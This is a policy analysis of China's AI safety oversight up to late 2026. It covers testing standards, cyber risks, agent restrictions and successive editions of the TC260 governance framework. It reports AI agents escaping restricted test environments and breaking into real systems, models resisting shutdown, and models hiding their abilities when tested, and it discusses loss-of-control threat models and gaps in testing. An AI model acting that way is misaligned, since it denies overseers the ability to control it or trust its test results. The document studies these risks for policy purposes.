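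A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack is harder to measure with questions, so testers have to give the model software tools and a practice network and see how far it gets. The standard's checks for backdoors and malicious inputs protect the chatbot from attackers, but they do not measure what it could do to someone else's computers. Some of the necessary expertise is already available, since China's national computer emergency team and a police research institute helped draft the standard.

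The tests are least suited to detecting loss of control, because the standard mainly samples a model's answers, and a model that behaved well during a test could still act differently later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than those of any other country or bloc it compares, but do not cover AI agents at all. Regulators have since begun to address agents separately.

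A regulator also needs to know that a dangerous model exists. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026, according to the American broadcaster VOA, and found that developers had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of them, though they may have tested others privately. Article 2 of the Measures leaves a larger gap by exempting models that a company has not offered to the public. A developer could therefore train a much more capable model and use it for its own research without filing or testing it under these rules.

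## What other dangers push the leadership toward oversight?

China's chatbot tests deal mainly with what a model writes, but by 2026 officials had also become alarmed about what AI could do to computer networks, confidential data and jobs, and about how much of the technology foreigners controlled. Most of the events that alarmed them happened after July 2024, so those events cannot explain why the Central Committee first called for AI oversight. But dependence on foreign technology was already a concern in 2024, when the Party's study guide objected to American export restrictions.

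### Cyberattacks and American models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was unusually good at finding flaws in software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports the company's claim that some of this ability came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Mythos found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, and it escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but planned to give a limited version to organisations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive work.

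No Chinese company was on the list. Such a model can help a company find and repair flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them, so companies without one are more likely to learn of flaws too late. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report from August 2026 based on unnamed sources, suggests that Chinese officials worried that someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. In September, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, included OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in his warning, so the concern extended beyond Anthropic.

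Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk found grudging respect in the technology press, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is known for his hostility to the Chinese government. Chinese diplomats were more dismissive. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained about "threat narratives" from American AI companies. The ministry was accusing these companies of exaggerating AI's dangers in the same week that Chen called two of their models a serious risk to China's infrastructure.

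Evidence of actual harm was still limited. Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but nobody had yet seen a matching rise in cyberattacks. The danger came from Chinese-speaking users as well as American ones. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for unknown flaws and found several in a major security product. Two of its members were apparently undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

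### The WeChat flaw

In September 2026 Chinese officials had an example involving WeChat, the country's most important app. Calif, a small security company in California, had built a worm that could take over WeChat accounts. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) says the team, working with AI, took about two days to find a flaw in the app and show that an attacker could use it, then another week to build the worm. The company thinks this would previously have taken a larger team months. Its researchers still chose the target and worked out how to test the worm safely, using three of their own phones.

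Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, which runs WeChat, on 24 July, and confirmed on 28 August that a repair protected all users. The flaw had remained open for about five weeks after Tencent learned of it, but Tencent said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk*.

The potential damage was very large, because people in China use WeChat to send messages, make payments and deal with the government. Zhao Minghao, a scholar of the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the ability to disable such a platform a new kind of nuclear weapon. i24NEWS's *1.4 مليار مستخدم في دائرة الخطر*, which relays his remark from the New York Times, also reports that Calif told the White House about the flaw, a disclosure unlikely to have reassured officials in Beijing.

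Zhao's comparison goes too far, since Tencent could repair this flaw on its own servers, and nobody can repair a city after a nuclear attack. Calif is more hopeful and concludes that AI also lets defenders find and fix flaws much faster. The company has a commercial reason to say so because it sells security services, but the case partly supports its claim. The case also supports the Chinese complaint about access, because defenders gain this advantage only if they have a capable model.

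### AI agents that entered real systems

The WeChat researchers directed their AI towards a target, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI models. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). The choice suited Beijing. Hugging Face made it because the American models were more tightly restricted and less useful for the work.

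The following month, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This was less serious than the intrusion at Hugging Face because it happened during a test by a government body that looks for such behaviour. But Chinese officials could no longer treat the problem as purely American.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told AFP that incidents of this kind were "warning shots" that had moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities. The investor Kevin Xu said in the same report, published by Gulf News, that how agents acting without human oversight affect cybersecurity would rank very high among the government's concerns. Both men follow Chinese policy closely, but neither speaks for the government.

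The known official response to cyber-capable models has been mostly talks. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about locking down access to AI. The Business Times also mentions discussions with Alibaba and other companies about the risks of their increasingly powerful models. Around the end of July, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed that companies release future models in tiers, giving fewer people access to the more dangerous ones. The government often uses this account to signal its thinking, but the posts are not binding on companies.

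### Data leaks and OpenClaw

An employee can leak a confidential document by pasting it into a foreign chatbot, without anyone breaking into a computer. AI agents make such leaks easier because people give them access to entire mailboxes and folders. The first big test of China's response was OpenClaw, an agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that answers emails, books restaurants and checks users in for flights. It came out in November 2025 and became so popular in China that people called using it "raising lobsters", after its mascot.

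OpenClaw is risky in an office because it can read private data, send information out, and read material from strangers, who may use it to mislead the agent. China's national computer emergency team warned that careless installation could let attackers into sensitive systems. According to TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*, the authorities were also concerned about mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding an instruction and deleting important files.

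In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, found that some notices banned employees from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required approval first. One unnamed source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

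The industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database advised other users to run the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible and keep a record of what it did. A state research academy planned to begin trials of standards for trustworthy agents later that month.

Some local governments, meanwhile, wanted to pay companies to use the same software. A district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. These policies may be consistent, because a start-up that books flights holds less sensitive data than a state bank. But the local officials probably cared more about attracting companies than about data security. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought regulators had acted unusually fast,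 but that companies and the public were adopting agents even faster.

### The warning about Claude Code

In the next official warning, on 8 July 2026, the National Vulnerability Database said it had found a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, a coding tool made by the US company Anthropic. It said the tool could send a user's region and identity markers to remote servers without consent. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports that organisations were to check their computers at once, then remove or upgrade the affected versions.

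Anthropic had already admitted the main point the week before, when one of its engineers, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that the company had launched the feature in March as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had meant to remove it "for a while". The problem the Chinese authorities described was real, but "backdoor" was an alarming word for it, because the term usually means a hidden way into a system and this code sent information out.

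Anthropic replied that people in China should not have had the product at all. Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that Claude Code is popular with Chinese developers, who reach it through private networks or resellers because Anthropic does not offer it there. Alibaba decided to ban its staff from using the tool from 10 July. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of copying its models through distillation.

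Chinese users may also leak data without choosing a foreign product. Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its users' requests on to Claude, according to Dima. The requests allegedly included military surveillance images from China and confidential information from Chinese technology companies. If this is true, an official who used only Chinese AI could still have sent secrets to an American company. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and campaigns for tighter limits on China's access to AI, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

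### Work and social order

The fears about hackers and leaks mostly involve foreigners, but the fear of job losses starts with the success of Chinese companies. Sacks describes a protest by Wuhan taxi drivers against Baidu's driverless cars. People who do the same work in the same city and have the same complaint can come together in this way without a foreign agency or a false rumour to provoke them.

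Sacks also reports that courts across China have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. She does not name the cases or give the legal grounds, so it is hard to tell how far other workers could rely on the rulings. Such rulings make it more expensive for employers to replace staff with software, at least if the staff sue. They do not restrict the software or require its developer to consider the effect on jobs.

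The courts may therefore be useful to the Party. They can compensate an individual worker without slowing an industry the government wants to promote, and the worker takes the complaint to a judge instead of the street. Sacks does not make this argument, and judges may simply be applying ordinary labour law. Her evidence shows that the leaders noticed one protest, but not that they asked for any AI rule because of it.

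AFP's reporters found broad support for tight regulation among people they interviewed in Shanghai in September 2026. One pharmaceutical worker compared companies to drivers, who would never ask for more red lights. A few street interviews cannot measure public opinion, particularly in a country where criticising policy can be risky. But they suggest that some people would welcome stricter rules, so regulators have less reason to expect public resistance.

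### Dependence on foreign technology

Chinese companies depend on foreign chips, software and, unofficially, AI models such as Claude. American export controls restrict their access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, which developers use to train large models. Chen's fourth risk was that leading countries would exploit such dependence in the name of national security. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* notes that Xi had also objected in July to stretching the idea of national security.

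Events in 2026 gave this fear considerable support. In June the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing two of its newest models to any foreign entity, and the company temporarily switched them off. It had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025. A bank that had built its systems on such a model could lose them overnight because of a decision in Washington.

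Some Chinese commentators expected worse. After the Mythos announcement, Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted help against hackers. It also argued that laboratories with weaker models learn a lot from the best ones as long as anyone can buy access. If American companies stop selling access to their best models, competitors may no longer be able to copy those models or even find out how they solve problems.

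China's response has been mainly industrial. According to China Daily, Chen called for more research on chips and basic software. Chinese companies have also released many open-weight models, which a foreign government cannot switch off. In June, Beijing retaliated by placing export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and BYD to a list of firms it said supported the Chinese military. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concluded from Chen's article in *Qiushi* that Beijing would keep building this kind of leverage.

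This fear can also discourage oversight. A government that wants Chinese models to spread around the world has a reason to avoid rules that delay their release, even though anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and its developer cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to hold back its technology. He meant foreign restrictions, but strict domestic rules could slow Chinese companies too.

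### Which fear explains which measure?

Fear of data leaks best explains the limits on OpenClaw. Officials set the strictest limits for workplaces that hold sensitive information, while other companies could keep using the software. The access that lets an agent leak a file can also let an attacker in, and officials warned about both risks in their notices. Bloomberg suggested that the Party also feared losing control of an important technology, as it once did with Alibaba's power over data. The subsidies are evidence against this, though local governments may have offered them without asking Beijing.

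The warning about Claude Code also fits the fear of leaks better than the fear of dependence. If the industry ministry had mainly wanted developers to rely less on American tools, it would have told them to stop using this one, but it allowed them to upgrade. Rivalry may still explain the harsh wording and the publicity. Alibaba went further than the ministry with its ban, and the company's quarrel with Anthropic could explain that just as well as concern about security could.

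The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 are hard to trace to a single cause. The intrusion at Hugging Face cannot have prompted them, because it happened two months later. They followed the OpenClaw notices in March and the Mythos announcement in April, and they cover software flaws, corrupted data and loss of control. OpenClaw is the likelier influence, since such a document usually takes more than a few weeks to prepare, but officials may have started work before either event.

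By September 2026, fear of cyberattacks had led to many more warnings than obligations. One reason is that Chinese regulators have no power over Anthropic or OpenAI. They could require Chinese developers to test their models for hacking ability, but the national standard for chatbots does not include such a test. The purpose of the talks with Alibaba and ByteDance is uncertain, because limiting access to advanced models would make it harder both for criminals to misuse them and for foreign competitors to copy them.

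Job losses, which Chen left out of his list, have led to even fewer duties for AI companies. The known costs fall on employers who lose in court. Dependence has affected policy more than the other three dangers, through research, open-weight models and trade retaliation. But these measures support Chinese developers and require little oversight in return.

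## How has the official list of AI risks changed since 2024?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, lists most of these dangers, from political rumours to blocked chip supplies, in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It published the first edition on 9 September 2024 and has issued a new one every September since. The biggest change concerns the loss of human control over AI. In 2024 TC260 treated this as something that might happen one day, but by 2026 it was describing this kind of behaviour in existing models.

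The first edition came out seven weeks after the Party published the July 2024 decision, and China Media Project treated it as an early sign of what the new oversight system might look like. TC260 instead says in the English text, reprinted by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), that the framework is meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Both explanations may be right, since TC260 could have begun drafting well before the decision.

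### Three classes of risk

In the first edition, TC260 sorted the risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology. For example, a model may reach answers nobody can explain, or a chatbot may recommend the wrong dose because it made up a medical study. Application risks come from careless or malicious use, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails. In 2025 TC260 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, such as call-centre staff across the country losing their jobs to chatbots.

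TC260 pairs each class of risk with technical countermeasures, and adds measures for the government and guidelines for those who develop models and those who build, run and use applications. Some countermeasures are practical, such as the recommendation that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training to stop AI from spreading knowledge about them. Others are more aspirational. China Media Project points out that in 2024 TC260 called for AI's reasoning to become explainable, but conceded elsewhere in the document that this needed more research. TC260 also advised the public to read service agreements carefully.

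Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the second edition went much further on jobs, weapons and open-weight models. In 2024, TC260 wrote vaguely that AI was changing traditional views of "employment, fertility, and education". A year later, it predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour and warned that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create for themselves.

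According to Sheehan and Singer, the second edition also contained the first authoritative official discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that other developers build on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious models. TC260's only remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A stricter remedy, such as compulsory testing before release, would have slowed open-weight releases, which the government generally supports.

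TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticizes open models more specifically. Users may remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy at once. The same paragraph also criticizes closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Chinese companies promote open-weight models partly because outsiders can inspect them, so the comparison also supports the industry's case for them.

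The third edition gives AI agents and robots their own headings. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains why in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026): in the early internet era, people moved activities and information from the real world into a virtual one, but now an agent can act in the virtual world and change the real one. For robots, TC260's concerns include injuries to people nearby, users who become emotionally dependent on a machine, and faults that spread through a whole group of warehouse machines.

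### Loss of control in the three editions

The 2024 list ended with a passage on loss of control. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out an AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* still described the document's treatment of frontier risks as "substantial". The passage was speculative, but it was notable because China had not had an official framework of this kind before.

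In 2025 TC260 added an explanation of how this might begin. The Straits Times reports that the new text describes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This matters for regulators because a sudden leap might leave testers no time to notice trouble and stop it, as they could if a model's abilities grew slowly.

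TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. A new appendix called for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let operators stop a system quickly. These measures would help with a system that malfunctions, but they are less reassuring against an AI that seeks power, since it might try to disable them.

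Chinese experts who explained the second edition stressed the new principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily, because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that existential risks had now entered policy considerations. Another commentary on the CAC's website mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". Sheehan and Singer think such commentaries help show how influential scholars read the document but are an imperfect guide to future regulation.

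The 2025 edition also uses "loss of control" for a risk that comes from people misusing an AI system that still follows instructions. TC260 warned of a loss of control over knowledge about weapons, meaning that terrorists or extremists might get this knowledge from an AI system. Counting references to the phrase can therefore mislead readers.

By September 2026 TC260 could point to reported incidents, not just hypothetical future ones. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, it cites industry reports that a few models had resisted being switched off, that others had hidden their abilities or actions when they recognised a test, and that some had broken out of test environments into real systems. The box names no model or company, but the last description matches what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face two months earlier.

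TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control or interrupt and safety test results harder to trust. Gao Wen and his co-authors raised the same doubt about tests in 2021, but about machines that did not yet exist. This doubt also applies to China's own chatbot tests.

This behaviour has also moved within the list. TC260 now puts it among the inherent risks of models, alongside invented facts, so developers should treat it as a defect in today's products. It appears again under cyberattacks, where TC260 describes an agent that breaks into a computer system without being told to while pursuing a legitimate task. The older fear of AI that escapes human control altogether remains among the derivative risks.

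TC260 goes further in the preface, writing that AI already shows signs of "self-acceleration" as models improve themselves. It asks whether the pace and direction of the technology might exceed what people can foresee and control, and says the question needs "attention and vigilance". This wording is much milder than the warning of an intelligence explosion in Gao's earlier paper.

In the box, TC260 cites industry reports, so the third edition is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than of how often models misbehave. Their concern seems genuine. On 1 September, two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The principle on loss of control also closely follows the wording of Xi's July 2026 speech in MIRI's excerpts, including its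 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

### Grading a system

In 2025 TC260 introduced a way to grade risk, because a long list of risks is not enough for a regulator to judge how much care a particular product needs. SESEC considers this grading and the finer risk classes the two main sources of change in that edition. The 2026 edition grades a system mainly by how intelligent it is and by where and how widely people use it. Regulators and companies then choose safeguards to match the grade. According to a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, there are five levels, with more detailed rules for each industry beneath them.

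Suppose a chain of 200 hospitals wants an AI agent that reads patients' records and orders their medicines. The use is sensitive because a wrong order could kill someone. The level of intelligence is high because the agent plans several steps and carries them out without asking. The scale is large because one fault could affect patients in all 200 hospitals on the same day. The agent would probably rank near the top for risk.

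The hospitals could reduce the risk without changing the underlying model. If the agent only drafted orders for a doctor to sign, it would have less freedom to act, and a trial in a single clinic would limit how many patients it could harm. The exact grade would depend on the rules for medicine. TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt the system to their own field. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 version still rather general and "a bit bureaucratic".

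TC260 also added an appendix on managing agents, which takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, compared with about two for the whole chapter on derivative risks. According to OhmyNews's summary, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down anything still running.

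In the hospital example, investigators could use the identity to trace a wrong order to the agent that placed it. The agent could read the records of patients who need medicine but not the hospital's payroll. A doctor would have to approve an unusually large dose. When the hospital replaced the agent, it would close the old account so that nobody could use it to order drugs.

OhmyNews compares these steps to the way a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff, and concludes that China has redefined agents as actors within an organisation rather than tools. That probably overstates the steps' significance, since careful companies already limit what ordinary software can access and close accounts they no longer need. The four agent risks in the main list are also familiar from computer security: stolen identities and excessive permissions, plans that go wrong, tampered tools, and corrupted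 memory.

TC260 had already identified 11 threats in a 90-page report on agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI took as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

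The grading system suits public products better than models that a laboratory keeps for its own research, which the chatbot rules also exempt. Few people would use such a model, and it would not make decisions in a hospital or a power station, so only its level of intelligence would raise its grade. Yet a model that helped improve itself would probably do so first inside a laboratory. TC260 has separate guidelines for research and development, but regulators would need to give intelligence much more weight than the other two factors for such a model to receive a high grade.

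Grading also depends on reliable tests. In a state television report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official from a CAC technical centre, admitted that regular professional testing still had gaps, and mentioned corrupted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework, described a system where companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. All three would be relying on the same weak evidence if the tests were poor.

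### From a list of risks to technical standards

Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 edition a "standards roadmap", because TC260 uses the framework to decide which technical standards to write. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, the committee published a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that set out the existing and future standards it would need. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by that autumn. Ten days after releasing the 2025 edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risk.

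A listed risk can therefore lead to a requirement for companies within about a year, though most do not. The US government's standards agency also has a voluntary framework for AI risk, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its own framework into binding standards much faster than the US.

The drafters are often the people who would have to carry out the standards. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third edition, mentions research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the CAC. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors in 2025. Their engineers know which measures are practical but also have a reason to prefer ones that do not delay a new model.

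Although TC260 publishes an official English translation of each edition of the framework, Sheehan and Singer concluded that it wrote the second mainly for a Chinese audience, not to impress foreigners. The first edition had already led to domestic standards, and TC260 released the second at China's annual Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly the following week. The third edition came out shortly before Xi was due to meet President Trump, but the date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose because TC260 released it at the same annual event.

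In September 2026, a body linked to the CAC published a report on frontier AI. Sacks says the report complements the new framework and thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo on AI safety. The report calls for developers to evaluate systems before deployment, and for monitoring and verification.

These proposals are closer than most of the framework to what Western safety researchers ask for, and they focus on the most capable models. Sacks's account does not suggest that they are compulsory. Officials had been raising similar worries for some weeks, and on 10 September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a headline about the regulator's warnings on loss of control and on AI in biology.

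### A guideline that binds nobody

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the second edition as a technical document, and China Media Project called the first a roadmap "or even a wishlist". In the Chinese version of his interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen says regulators can use the third edition as a standard for judging a company's conduct. That would give companies that expect an inspection good reason to follow it, but Wen gives no example of a regulator using it this way.

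The list also includes risks that no company can fix. In the third edition, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. It lists this among the inherent risks of the technology, alongside faulty chips and insecure software components. OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause in the document, but TC260 had already complained of "malicious" blocking by other states in 2024.

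There is a reasonable safety argument for including supply, since a hospital that can no longer get software updates may have to keep using a version with known flaws. But TC260 could have made this point without accusing anyone, and unlike an invented answer, a foreign government's trade policy is not a property of the technology. The clause also lets officials present buying Chinese chips as a safety measure, whether or not those chips are safer.

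### Does the breadth weaken the framework?

The third edition covers more than thirty risks. OhmyNews notes that they include threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare, a loss of cultural diversity and the strain that AI puts on carbon targets. The appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentary argues that American officials worry about technology escaping human control, while Chinese officials worry about it escaping the order of state and society. The two governments could therefore mean different things by the same words in negotiations.

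Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters, in an interview cited by Outlook India, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The third edition supports his claim of agreement, because an American safety researcher would recognise nearly everything in its box on autonomous behaviour. Negotiators could discuss that part of the list and leave the rest aside.

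It is harder to tell how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in the 2025 edition. Sheehan and Singer could point only to its record, in which control of political content had driven the binding rules, and they expected this to continue. A regulator with limited staff can satisfy much of the framework by expanding its checks on what chatbots write, which it already does well.

Other official documents suggest that loss of control remained a fairly low priority after the second edition. On 22 September 2025, a week after making the prevention of loss of control a governing principle, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They explain how to classify and grade incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they did not explicitly address frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank later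 ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

A shorter list might not have helped, though. If TC260 had included only the government's most urgent concerns in 2024, it would probably have left out loss of control. Because the list was broad, its drafters could include a speculative danger with little political risk and expand the passage when evidence appeared. The breadth does more harm where TC260 mixes technical problems with complaints about other countries, because foreign readers may dismiss the whole document as propaganda.

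The greater weakness is that TC260 can add a risk to its list without anyone having to act on it. Agents are the most likely exception. They have gone from a brief mention in the list to a detailed appendix, and by September 2026 China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for their safety. Nobody has proposed a comparable requirement for the self-accelerating AI described in the preface.

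## What oversight has been built since the call?

By October 2026 China had guidelines for AI agents, rules for companion chatbots, an emergency guide for AI services and a national AI safety association, but no general AI law or single regulator for AI safety. The Central Committee called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety in July 2024, and set 2029 as the deadline for every reform in its decision. Officials have since said much more about what the system should do than about who should run it.

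### Monitoring, warning and response

Xi gave the first outline of this oversight at the Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025. He asked officials to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The purpose is to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", in the official English wording of China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

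Xi did not explain how the three parts would work. Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into bank computers. A testing body that monitors new models would discover this, officials would warn the banks before criminals used it, and an emergency plan would set out who shuts down which systems if an attack succeeds.

Specialists in a DigiChina forum disagreed about how much was new. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that China's leaders had never called AI's risks "unprecedented". They also found it unusual for such a summary to spend a whole paragraph on safety, which normally gets a sentence or two. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed, since the summary did not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who lectured the Politburo, was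 known for work on computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the kind of AI then advancing fastest.

Toner's caution has proved fairly well founded. The government did not issue its policy on agents until thirteen months after the session, and Xi's formula still does not specify which dangers officials should monitor.

The formula of monitoring, warning and response may have come from the scientists. China's new safety association had handed out papers in Paris two months earlier, and ChinaTalk thought the formula was closer to these than to previous policy statements. In one of them, the association asked for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human existence. But the three steps are also ordinary stages of disaster management in China. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms and in the national emergency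 plan of February 2025, so officials could have taken the wording from their own documents.

Xi used the formula again in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. On 9 October the Party leadership and the State Council repeated it in joint guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. According to VOA, the guidelines contain 19 measures, most about research, industry and data. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* mentions AI-enabled phones, humanoid robots and national pilot bases for industrial AI.

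The guidelines give the formula more weight because both the Party and the government have now signed it. But the leaders were still asking officials to set up these systems eighteen months after Xi first asked, which suggests that they did not consider the systems complete. The guidelines also do not create a detailed regulatory system. VOA reports that agencies still have to write the standards, decide how to enforce them and define what companies must do.

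The leaders were stricter about money. Reuters reports that they will hold officials accountable for major losses caused by "blind investment" in fashionable industries. Wasting public money on a robot factory could therefore end a local official's career, but the guidelines don't identify which agency to call if a robot's software becomes dangerous.

### The emergency plan and national legislation

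China's leaders revised the national emergency plan in February 2025. It covers how the Party's Central Committee and the State Council handle the most serious emergencies, and guides lower levels of government, according to the text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025). The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. Accidents include cybersecurity and data security incidents, as well as industrial accidents, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Threats to social order include terrorism and mass protests.

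An AI agent that shut down a port's computers would fit the accident category, and a deepfake that brought angry crowds onto the streets would fit the one for social order. The plan therefore supports the view that officials see technical failures of AI as something like industrial accidents, which is apparently also reflected in the July 2024 decision. But its main purpose is to organise the government's response once something has gone wrong, and developers would not learn from its categories how to test a model.

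The legislature added a clause on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. Concordia AI found that the clause introduced no legal requirements. It may still help regulators, who can cite it when they write binding rules.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mainly guides ministries and public investment. Xinhuanet's *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (2025), a report on AI in industry, quotes the official recommendations for the plan. They call for faster innovation in AI, breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The October 2026 guidelines contain almost the same list. Both passages are about developing the industry, and neither gives regulators new powers over it.

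A general AI law could settle which agency is in charge and what penalties it can impose, but progress has been slow. The State Council's legislative plan for 2025 referred to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", and the legislature's plan largely repeated the previous year's wording. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, concluded that an AI law was on the agenda but not a priority. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. If officials were still researching the law, a final text was probably some way off. Until a law passes, regulators have to rely on penalties in older laws, as they do with chatbots.

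The State Council's general office has also issued guidelines on AI and jobs. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying China Media Group, reports that the guidelines set 18 tasks in six areas, including teaching workers digital skills, strengthening labour protection and monitoring risks to employment. The tasks seem to be mainly for officials, and companies can still replace workers with software.

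### Agents, companions and lawsuits

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued their policy on AI agents in May 2026. They ask developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They list software flaws, algorithm manipulation, data poisoning (when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from) and "operational loss of control" as security risks. The last term seems to cover ordinary failures, such as an agent that keeps placing orders after its owner has told it to stop, as well as more alarming ones.

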